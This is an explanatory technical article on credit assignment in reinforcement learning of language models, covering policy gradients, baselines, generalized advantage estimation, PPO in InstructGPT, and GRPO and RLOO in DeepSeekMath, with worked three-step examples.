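# Credit assignment across reasoning steps and sampled answers in reinforcement learning of language models

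## What credit assignment means in training a language model

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and is adjusted to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. When many actions come before a single reward, the training method has to estimate how much each action contributed to that reward, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, trace the term to Marvin Minsky in 1961 and note that psychologists had earlier encountered the same difficulty, which they called the distal reward problem. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define credit assignment as learning the influence of an action on an outcome from a finite amount of experience. The problem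 is difficult because experience is limited; given endless attempts, even a crude rule can separate the useful actions from the useless ones.

For a language model, the actions are the tokens it writes, which are words or parts of words. A model training on mathematics may write a derivation of many pages and receive a single mark, 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The mark is the same however many lines of the derivation decided the result. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts the length of an answer at around 500 tokens for easy school problems and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition problems. Agents that use tools over many turns routinely produce 100,000 to 500,000 tokens before anyone can tell whether the task succeeded.

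### One answer, one reward

Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. It stops when it draws an end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in the standard terms of reinforcement learning. The state $s_t$ is the prompt $x$ together with the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token $y_t$. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model, which gives the probability of each next token, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. A rollout is one complete answer. Each new state is the previous state with the new token added, so the only randomness in the process comes from the model's draws.

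Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, also write the reward as zero at every token except the last, where the whole score $R$ arrives. A score for a complete rollout is called an outcome reward. The return from a given position is the sum of all rewards from there to the end. With only one reward and no discounting, the return is $R$ at every position, from the opening word to the decisive line of algebra. Other branches of reinforcement learning often discount, counting a distant reward for less than a near one. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that language model training almost never does this because the reward is a judgement on the whole text, and discounting would reduce the weight of the early tokens for no good reason.

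### Value and advantage in a three-step problem

Suppose a model solves a problem in three steps, where a step is a stretch of tokens treated as one move in the reasoning. In step 1, it chooses method A or method B, each with probability 1/2. In step 2, it carries out the method, succeeding with probability 3/4 for A and 1/4 for B. In step 3, it restates the result unchanged as the final answer. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

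The value of a state is the expected final reward if the current policy continues from there:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s].$$

When rewards are 0 or 1, the value is the probability that the final answer will be correct. Before the model has written anything, the value is 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 0.5, which is the model's pass rate on the problem. The value is 0.75 after A and 0.25 after B. After step 2 it is either 1 or 0, and it doesn't change during step 3.

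The advantage of an action is the amount by which taking it changes what one should expect. Formally it is $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. Since the next state follows with certainty and no reward arrives on the way, $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is just the value of the next state, and

$$\mathrm{Adv}_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

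where the value after the last step is $R$ itself. Choosing A has an advantage of 0.75 − 0.5 = +0.25. Suppose now that the model answers the problem four times and produces the answers A-right, A-right, A-slip and B-slip.

| Sampled answer | Reward | Advantage of step 1 | Advantage of step 2 | Advantage of step 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-right | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0 | +0.5 |
| A-right | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0 | +0.5 |
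| A-slip | 0 | +0.25 | −0.75 | 0 | −0.5 |
| B-slip | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.5 |

In each row the sum equals the reward minus the starting value of 0.5. This holds for any number of steps, because each intermediate value enters the sum once with a plus and once with a minus:

$$\sum_t \mathrm{Adv}_t = R - V(s_0).$$

A sum that collapses in this way is said to telescope. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *OPPO*, call the right-hand side a credit budget. The outcome and the pass rate fix the total, but not how it is divided among the tokens. The A-slip answer has −0.5 to divide, and the correct division gives the choice of method a positive share and the slip a share below −0.5.

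An advantage measures how useful a choice is to the model as it currently is, not whether the choice is correct. Method B may be sound mathematics but still have an advantage of −0.25 because this model carries it out badly. That advantage would rise to zero if the model learned to carry out both methods equally well. The advantage also depends on the comparison, so A's is 0.25 relative to the policy's average choice but 0.5 relative to B alone. Zhang warns against treating such quantities as a single unspecified number called credit, since each choice of reference action and continuation defines a different quantity.

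The telescoping sum, in which the advantages of the actions add up to the return minus the starting value, holds only when the environment is not random. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, give the example of two people who buy lottery tickets, one of whom wins. Both choices of numbers had the same expected payoff, so the winner's gain came from the draw. In a random environment, the sum needs a further term for the environment's effect on the return. Plain text generation doesn't need this term, but a model that calls tools may well need it. Yifan Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, therefore limits the identity to tools whose output is fully determined by what came before.

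### The policy gradient

Training adjusts $\theta$ so as to raise the expected reward $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x,y)$, where the sum runs over every possible answer $y$. The gradient of $J$ is the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises it fastest. Nobody can enumerate all the answers, but a short piece of algebra turns the gradient into an average over sampled ones. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla \log \pi$,

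$$\nabla J = \sum_y R\,\nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum, and

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

This is the policy gradient. Inside the sum, $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$ is the change in parameters that would make token $y_t$ more likely, and its multiplier sets the size and sign of that change. The REINFORCE algorithm (Williams, 1992) samples answers and averages this expression over them. Credit assignment in language model training is the choice of the multiplier.

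Using $R$ itself is correct on average but wasteful. With rewards of 0 and 1 the wrong answers contribute nothing, and the right ones push up everything they contain. The usual improvement is to subtract a baseline $b$, a reference score, and to weight each token by $R - b$. Answers that beat the baseline become more likely and the rest less likely. The subtraction leaves the expected gradient alone, because in any state

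$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = b \sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities of the possible next tokens always add up to 1, so pushing all of them with equal weight has no net effect. This argument works only if $b$ does not depend on the token it applies to. Schulman and colleagues prove that $b$ can be any function of the earlier states and actions, so it may change from one position to the next as long as it is fixed before the model draws the token. With $V(s_t)$ as the baseline, the weight $R - V(s_t)$ averages to the advantage of the token. They also list six weights that give the same expected gradient, including the total reward, $Q$ and the advantage, and observe that the advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance.

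### Which answers, and which steps

The weight on a token can vary between answers and between tokens within one answer. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, distinguish these as credit between rollouts and credit within a rollout. *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026) makes the same split by multiplying the reward minus a baseline, which evaluates the rollout, by a separate weight for each position, which allocates the result.

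Deciding which answers to reinforce requires comparing their rewards with a baseline, which can be the prediction of a second network, called a critic, or the average reward of several answers to the same prompt. In the example, the four sampled rewards average 0.5, which happens to be the true pass rate. Deciding which steps to reinforce requires an estimate of how the value changed during the answer, which a single final reward does not provide. The simplest method does without this estimate and gives every token of an answer the same weight, here $R - 0.5$. Lambert describes this as treating the whole answer as one action. Every step then receives +0.5 in both A-right answers and −0.5 in A-slip and B-slip.

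### Noise in place of bias

Uniform credit is wrong for the A-slip answer. It pushes the model away from method A with a weight of −0.5, although A was the better choice, with a true advantage of +0.25. It also penalises the restatement in step 3, which had no effect. Mishra and colleagues call this a credit assignment failure, which is accurate for a single answer.

The error averages out over many answers. Of the answers that open with A, three quarters end correctly and give that choice a credit of +0.5, while one quarter end in a slip and give it −0.5. The average credit is 3/4 × 0.5 − 1/4 × 0.5 = +0.25, which is the true advantage.

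The telescoping identity explains why. Since $R - V(s_0)$ is the sum of all the step advantages, uniform credit gives each step its own advantage plus those of all the others. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) calls the part that comes from other steps "aliased credit". In the A-slip answer, the choice of method A receives −0.5, which is its own advantage of +0.25 plus −0.75 from the slip. The contributions of later steps average out to zero because an advantage is a deviation from the policy's average outcome. After A, for example, the average is 3/4 × 0.25 − 1/4 × 0.75 = 0. The contributions of earlier steps do not average out, but the model has already taken those steps when it makes its choice, so they act as a baseline. In step 2 after A, a right move receives +0.5 although its advantage is +0.25, and a slip receives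 −0.5 although its advantage is −0.75. Both figures include the 0.25 gained by choosing A, and adding the same amount to every option leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

The *OPPO* paper loosely describes constant credit as distributing $R - V(s_0)$ uniformly over the tokens, but every token receives the whole amount. The three steps of A-slip therefore receive −1.5 in total, although $R - V(s_0)$ is −0.5. The average credit is correct only if each step receives the whole amount. If each received a third, the choice of A would average only +0.083.

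An estimate is biased if its average over many samples differs from the true value, and noisy if individual samples vary widely around that average. Uniform credit is unbiased but noisy, and we can compute how noisy it is in this example. Let one parameter $\theta$ set the probability of choosing A through $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, with $\theta = 0$ for now. The pass rate is 1/4 + $p$/2, and its slope with respect to $\theta$ is 0.125, which is the gradient that training estimates. Each sampled answer contributes step 1's credit multiplied by +0.5 if the model chose A, or by −0.5 if it chose B.

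| Credit given to step 1 | Average contribution | Variance | Answers needed for a standard error of one tenth of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 0.125 | 0.109 | 700 |
| Reward minus 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.047 | 300 |
| True advantage | 0.125 | 0 | 1 |

All three methods agree on average. With groups of four answers and a baseline of 0.5, about 5% of groups push the model towards the worse method, and in another 21% the contributions cancel out.

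True advantages do not give the lowest variance at every step, though. For step 2 after A, the variance is 0.047 with the true advantage and only 0.012 with reward minus 0.5. A mistake there is rare, and a rare choice has a large gradient, which the true advantage multiplies by −0.75. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) discusses the general rule that the baseline that minimises variance is an average of the reward weighted by the squared size of the gradient. For step 2 after A, this baseline is 0.25, even though the value in that state is 0.75. Summed over the parameters for both steps, the variance is 0.076 with uniform credit and 0.064 with true advantages, a difference that would hardly justify much effort.

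Uniform credit becomes much noisier than true advantages when an answer includes text that has no bearing on the result. Suppose the model can word its restatement in two equally likely ways. Either wording has a true advantage of zero, which adds no noise. Uniform credit pushes the chosen wording up or down by 0.5 depending on how step 2 went, which adds 0.0625 to the total variance. Ten such choices bring the total to 0.70, about eleven times the figure for true advantages. A real model uses the same parameters at every token, so its noise will not add up this neatly, but Li, Xu and colleagues describe the same two causes at full scale. The sum of the token gradients wanders further as answers grow longer, like a random walk, and the single final reward multiplies the whole sum. In their experiments, training often went well for hundreds of steps and then collapsed as the gradient surged.

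The proof that the baseline term cancels also assumes that the policy being trained generated the answers. In practice, one system usually generates the answers and another computes the gradients. The two systems give slightly different probabilities, and the generating copy may be several updates old, so the data are off-policy. Multiplying each answer's contribution by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies restores the cancellation, but trainers usually cap or clip this ratio to stop a few extreme values from dominating. Han and Hu show that after clipping, the baseline term no longer averages to zero in general, so changing the baseline can affect the expected update as well as its noise.

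A less noisy alternative to uniform credit needs the values 0.75 and 0.25, but can only estimate them. Suppose it estimates 0.5 after either method. If the credit for step 1 is the change in estimated value, that credit is zero in every answer, and the model never learns to prefer A however many answers it samples. This error is bias, which Schulman and colleagues consider more harmful than noise because more data does not remove it and training may settle on a solution that is not even a local optimum. The same estimate does not cause this problem when used as a baseline. Subtracting it from the answer's actual reward gives $R - 0.5$, which again averages +0.25 for the choice of A.

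## PPO with a learned critic in InstructGPT

InstructGPT is the best-known early language model trained with a critic, the second network that predicts value. OpenAI made it by training GPT-3 to follow users' instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes versions with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, trained in three stages. First, contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Next, contractors ranked several sampled answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. OpenAI then used proximal policy optimization (PPO) to train the imitating model to produce answers that scored well with the reward model. PPO is a policy-gradient method for reinforcement learning that limits how far each round of updates can move the model.

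Much of the procedure came from two earlier OpenAI projects. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained GPT-2 to continue text in a chosen style and to summarise articles. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) extended the method to larger models summarising Reddit posts. InstructGPT applied it to the range of tasks customers requested, and labelers preferred answers from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. That comparison covers all three stages together, so it does not measure how well the critic assigned credit.

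### A reward learned from comparisons

The reward model is a language model with 6 billion parameters whose last layer outputs a single number instead of next-token probabilities. Each labeler ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. For a pair in which the labeler preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_{\text{RM}}(x,y_w) - r_{\text{RM}}(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

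The gap between two answers' scores therefore estimates the log-odds that a labeler will prefer one to the other. A gap of 1 means about a 73% chance that the labeler prefers the higher-scoring answer. The loss depends only on these gaps, so OpenAI set the zero point separately, by shifting all scores so that the labelers' own example answers averaged 0.

The resulting reward is fairly noisy. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the held-out group's preferences, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a reward model could hardly have done much better.

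The reward model scores only complete answers. Ouyang and colleagues call the task a bandit environment, in which the model receives a prompt, gives one response and gets one reward, and the episode ends. PPO still treats every token as a separate action and needs an advantage for each.

### A penalty at every token

Before training on the score, OpenAI subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the imitating model, written $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ for "supervised fine-tuning". The reward for a whole answer is

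$$R(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The average of the log-ratio over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The logarithm splits into one term per token:

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_t \mid s_t)} \;+\; \begin{cases} r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) & \text{at the last token} \\ 0 & \text{elsewhere.} \end{cases}$$

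*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), an open reproduction of the summarisation work, shows these rewards for one summary. The end-of-sequence token receives the reward model's score of 4.5, and the other tokens receive only their drift penalties.

The penalty makes the reward dense by giving every token a reward, but these rewards carry no information about which step was right. In the three-step example, suppose the imitating model chose method A with probability 1/4 and the current policy chooses it with probability 1/2. With InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, choosing A receives a reward of −0.02 × ln 2 ≈ −0.014, while choosing B receives 0.02 × ln 1.5 ≈ 0.008. If the probability of a slip has not changed, the slip receives zero reward from the penalty. The token-level rewards thus penalise the better method, A, equally in A-right and A-slip, and do not penalise the mistake.

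Ziegler and colleagues explain that the penalty preserves variety in the answers and keeps the policy within the range where the learned reward is valid. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* tested a range of penalty strengths. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with heavier optimisation the labelers' ratings fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the two moved in opposite directions. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, two runs of a 1-billion-parameter model reached a high reward even after the penalty was subtracted, yet a GPT judge preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Some of the summaries had no spaces between words. For InstructGPT, labelers gave poor ratings to models trained with $\beta$ at 0 or 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

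A uniform penalty can also hinder changes that the task needs. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) weights each token's penalty by how certain the original model was at that point, so training can more freely change tokens where that model was unsure. This weighting outperformed the uniform penalty in experiments on adding long numbers.

### Training the critic

The critic $V_\psi$, with parameters $\psi$, predicts at each token the sum of all rewards still to come, which is the final score less the remaining drift penalties. Its loss is the squared error

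$$L_V(\psi) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\big(V_\psi(s_t) - \hat V_t\big)^2\Big],$$

where the simplest target $\hat V_t$ is the return that followed position $t$ in the sampled answer. This target is 1 or 0 in the three-step example. After A it is 1 in three quarters of the answers and 0 in the rest, and the prediction with the smallest average squared error is 0.75, the true value. In this way scores for finished answers can teach a network to evaluate unfinished ones.

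A learned critic only works if it can generalise. InstructGPT's training used 256,000 sampled answers on about 31,000 different prompts, so each prompt came up roughly eight times, and the policy kept changing between those samples. The critic therefore had to learn the value of a partial answer mostly from answers to other prompts.

OpenAI initialized the critic as a copy of the reward model. Both had 6 billion parameters regardless of the policy's size, so the largest policy was 29 times the size of its critic. Ouyang and colleagues also considered a reward model with 175 billion parameters, which might have predicted preferences better. However, its training was less stable, which made it a worse starting point for a critic, and it would have required much more compute. In preliminary experiments, the smaller reward model led to equally strong policies.

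The critic was also a separate network from the policy. Ziegler and colleagues had used one network for both, but *Learning to summarize from human feedback* found that separate networks reached a higher reward. Separation also prevents the critic's early updates from damaging what the policy learned in pretraining. According to Lambert, starting the critic from the reward model became the standard choice, and Tülu 3 used the same initialization when training on answers that a program could check.

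A copy of the reward model is not yet a good critic, because the reward model was trained only on the score at the last token. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* reports that its outputs at earlier tokens are almost always negative, whatever the quality of the text. If the copy predicts −2 just before an end-of-sequence token that receives a score of 4.5, that token is credited with the difference of +6.5, even though the text before it determined the score. The copy learns to evaluate partial answers only through further training on observed returns.

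The reproduction also limits how fast the critic changes. The critic's loss is the larger of two squared errors, one for the new prediction and one for the new prediction clipped to within 0.2 of the old one. Once a prediction has moved 0.2 towards its target, moving it further no longer reduces the loss for that batch.

### Generalized advantage estimation

Given a critic, the simplest estimate of an action's advantage is the change in prediction across it, plus any reward that arrives on the way:

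$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which is 1 in InstructGPT, and the value after the last token is 0. A longer-sighted estimate compares the current prediction with the one two actions later, or three, or with the final outcome. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), from the 2015 paper by Schulman and colleagues, averages all of these. The estimate that looks $k$ actions ahead has weight $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and the average simplifies to

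$$\widehat{\mathrm{Adv}}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

For the A-slip answer, with a perfect critic, one action per step and no drift penalty, the changes $\delta_t$ are the true advantages, +0.25, −0.75 and 0. GAE with $\lambda$ = 0 leaves them unchanged. With $\lambda$ = 0.95, the credit for the first step is 0.25 − 0.95 × 0.75 ≈ −0.46.

| $\lambda$ | Step 1 (choose A) | Step 2 (slip) | Step 3 (restate) |
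|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 0.95 | −0.46 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.75 | 0 |

At $\lambda$ = 1 each step receives $R - V(s_t)$, the final reward minus the critic's current prediction. This still improves on uniform credit, which gives all three steps −0.5. The restatement now receives 0 because the answer had already failed and the critic predicted that failure. But the choice of A is still penalized for the slip.

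If the critic were perfect, there would be no reason to raise $\lambda$ above 0 for this first step. Trainers raise it because a critic can be wrong, like the one at the end of the previous section that predicts 0.5 after either method. The table below gives the average credit for choosing A with each critic, and how much the credit varies between answers when the critic is perfect.

| $\lambda$ | Average, perfect critic | Standard deviation, perfect critic | Average, critic that cannot tell A from B |
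|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | +0.25 | 0.41 | +0.24 |
| 1 | +0.25 | 0.43 | +0.25 |

Lowering $\lambda$ gives more weight to the critic's predictions and less to the observed outcome, which reduces noise but adds bias from the critic's errors. Schulman and colleagues point out that a $\lambda$ below 1 introduces bias only when the critic is inaccurate, whereas a discount factor below 1 introduces bias even when the critic is accurate. In simulated control tasks, *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017) found that lower values of $\lambda$ gave faster progress early in training but worse final results than higher values.

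With only three actions, 0.95 is nearly the same as 1, but in a language model each token is an action, so the difference becomes large. The weight on a change $l$ tokens later is $0.95^l$, which falls to a half after about 14 tokens and to 0.6% after 100. If the slip came 100 tokens after the choice of A, a perfect critic would give that choice about +0.246, close to its true advantage. If the critic could not tell the methods apart until then, the average credit for choosing A would be only about +0.0015.

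Ouyang and colleagues don't list a value of $\lambda$ among their reinforcement learning settings. Both *Learning to summarize from human feedback* and its open reproduction used 0.95. The reproduction also normalized the advantages in each batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the final weight on a token depended partly on the other answers in the batch.

### Clipped updates

Generating answers is expensive, so PPO makes several updates from each batch. After the first update the answers are slightly off-policy, and PPO corrects for this at each token with an importance ratio:

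$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the answers. The ratio covers one token and ignores the changed probability of the text before it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, combine it with the estimated advantage in the objective

$$J_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \widehat{\mathrm{Adv}}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\widehat{\mathrm{Adv}}_t\big)\Big],$$

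where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest end of the range. On the first update every ratio is 1, and the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient with the estimated advantage as the weight.

InstructGPT used $\varepsilon$ = 0.2, so the ratio is clipped to between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose the model chose A with probability 0.5 and the A-slip answer gives that choice a credit of −0.46. This answer pushes the probability of A down until it reaches 0.4, where the ratio is 0.8 and the objective becomes flat. Now suppose other answers in the batch have pushed the probability of A up to 0.65. The ratio is 1.3, which is outside the range, but the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the A-slip answer still pushes the probability down. Clipping therefore removes a token's gradient only when its probability has already moved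 past the range in the direction of its credit.

The 2017 paper's evidence for clipping comes from seven simulated robotics tasks with very small networks. Schulman and colleagues scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at $\varepsilon$ = 0.2, 0.74 with the best KL penalty in place of clipping, and −0.39 with neither.

Clipping probably mattered less in InstructGPT than in the earlier summarisation project, which passed over each batch four times. For InstructGPT, OpenAI split each batch of 512 answers into eight parts and used each part for one update before sampling fresh answers, so by the last update the policy had changed only seven times since it produced the batch. The drift penalty covers a longer period because it compares the policy with the model from before reinforcement learning began, which was about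 4,000 updates back by the end of training.

### What changes in reasoning tasks

In mathematics or programming, a program can often check the result, so the reward does not depend on a model of human preferences. The value of a partial answer is then a probability of success, whereas in InstructGPT it was an expected score on a scale with an arbitrary zero. Keeping the policy close to its starting point also matters less, because there is no learned reward to become unreliable as the policy moves away. Lambert notes that many training programs for reasoning turn off the KL penalty, which leaves the final result as the only reward.

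Answers to reasoning problems are also far longer. OpenAI capped InstructGPT's responses at about 1,000 tokens, and the contractors' example answers averaged 38 tokens for their own prompts and 88 for customers' prompts. With $\lambda$ = 0.95, a prediction error 38 tokens into an answer still counts toward the first token's credit at 14% of its full weight. In a 10,000-token answer to a competition problem, the final result has almost no direct effect on the early tokens' credit, which depends almost entirely on the critic's predictions.

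The critic also takes up memory. PPO needs the policy, the frozen starting model, the reward model and the critic, and a checkable reward removes only the reward model. Because the critic is trained, it takes far more memory than a frozen model of the same size. OpenAI kept a 16-bit and a 32-bit copy of each parameter, and the Adam optimiser adds two running averages per parameter. If those averages also take 32 bits each, the total is 14 bytes per parameter before gradients, or 84 gigabytes for InstructGPT's critic. A critic as large as the biggest policy would have needed about 2.5 terabytes. Lambert gives two reasons for the later move to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic: it saves memory, and there is no established practice for training a value function from a language model.

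## Comparing answers within a group in DeepSeekMath and DeepSeek-R1

Instead of using a critic, GRPO has the model answer the same question several times and uses the average reward of those answers as the baseline for each. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *DeepSeekMath* while training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. They wanted to avoid PPO's critic because it is usually about as large as the policy and is hard to train to be accurate at every token when only the last token receives a score.

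### The group baseline and the algorithm

With rewards of 0 and 1, uniform credit is each answer's reward minus the pass rate. Nobody knows the pass rate exactly, but the average reward of $G$ answers to the same question estimates it without bias. For a question with a pass rate of 0.5, the standard error of that estimate is 0.25 with four answers and 0.06 with 64. Shao and colleagues also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so every token of answer $i$ receives

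$$\widehat{\mathrm{Adv}}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

The answers A-right, A-right, A-slip and B-slip have rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. GRPO therefore gives every token of the A-right answers an advantage of +1 and every token of the other two an advantage of −1. (Software that divides by $G-1$ in the standard deviation gives ±0.87.) If all the answers to a question earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question in that round. With groups of four, this happens about two thirds of the time at a pass rate of 0.1 and an eighth of the time at a pass rate of 0.5.

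The full algorithm runs as follows.

1. Copy the current policy and keep the copy as the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.
2. Draw a batch of questions and freeze a second copy of the policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$.
3. Sample $G$ answers to each question from $\pi_{\text{old}}$.
4. Score every answer with the reward model.
5. Compute the advantages within each group and give each answer's advantage to all its tokens.
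6. Update the policy $\mu$ times to raise the objective below.
7. Go back to step 2 for the next batch. After a set number of batches, retrain the reward model on fresh answers mixed with 10% of its old data, and start again from step 1.

The objective for one question is

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\bigg[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\widehat{\mathrm{Adv}}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\widehat{\mathrm{Adv}}_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}\Big)\bigg],$$

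where $|y_i|$ is the length of answer $i$ in tokens. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ and the clipping come from PPO unchanged. The drift penalty has moved, though. InstructGPT subtracted it from the reward, so it became part of every advantage. GRPO subtracts it from the objective, and the advantage depends on the scores alone. The penalty on a token also has a new form,

$$D_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1,$$

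with both probabilities taken at that token. Suppose the reference model chooses method A with probability 1/4 and the current policy with probability 1/2. Then $D$ is 0.193 when the policy chooses A and 0.095 when it chooses B. The average is 0.144, which is exactly the KL divergence between the two. The plain log-ratio has the same average, but it is negative for B. The new form is never negative, so no token earns a bonus for being one that the reference model liked more.

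### Leaving one answer out

A baseline leaves the expected gradient alone only if it does not depend on the token it applies to. The group average breaks this rule, because it includes the answer's own reward. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each answer with the average of the others:

$$R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i} R_j = \frac{G}{G-1}\big(R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)\big).$$

In the example, each right answer gets 1 − 1/3 = +2/3, and each wrong answer gets 0 − 2/3 = −2/3. As the right-hand side shows, including an answer's own reward in the average shrinks every weight by the same factor, 3/4 for four answers and 63/64 for 64. A slightly larger learning rate makes up for this. Dividing by the standard deviation is a bigger change because it alters how much each question counts relative to the others.

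In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) applied RLOO to training from human preferences and used it to argue that a whole answer can be treated as one action. The only randomness in text generation comes from the model's own sampling, and only the finished answer is scored, so the prompt can be treated as the only state and the answer as the only action.

The two descriptions give the same gradient, since weighting an answer by a number is the same as weighting each of its tokens by it. The substantive claim is that the values of partial answers are not worth estimating. The lack of randomness does not establish this, because the three-step problem has no randomness either, and its value still rises from 0.5 to 0.75 when the model chooses A. The argument must therefore depend on how noisy the gradients are. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that a pretrained model puts nearly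 all its probability on a few tokens at each point, so its gradients vary less than those of a policy that starts from random parameters, and reducing that variance further does not justify the bias a critic introduces.

Their experiments on summaries and dialogue support this. When they ran PPO with $\lambda$ set to 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0, the reward fell with each decrease in $\lambda$. They also measured how often GPT-4, used in place of human judges, preferred each model's output to a reference text.

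| Method | Summaries | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| Whole answer as one action, running average as baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Each token an action, learned baseline, no clipping | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |

The two middle rows are the most direct test of the argument, and there the learned baseline at every token gave no improvement. The gap to PPO is harder to interpret. On the Llama dialogue task, the PPO model's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, against about 61 for RLOO, so that PPO run may have gone wrong. All of these tasks also fit into 512 tokens, including the prompt, and none involves a long derivation that one wrong line can invalidate.

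### DeepSeekMath and R1-Zero

The main DeepSeekMath run started from a model already trained on worked solutions. It used about 144,000 questions related to two benchmarks, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), and sampled 64 answers of at most 1,024 tokens for each question. The trainers made a single update after each round of sampling, so every ratio $\rho$ was 1 and clipping had no effect. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, where no open model had passed 50% before. It also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese benchmark that contributed no questions to this stage of training.

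The rewards came from a learned model rather than a program that checks answers. Shao and colleagues also describe a variant that scores each step, but do not say which version produced these figures. The run is good evidence that a group average can replace a critic, but weaker evidence about outcome rewards.

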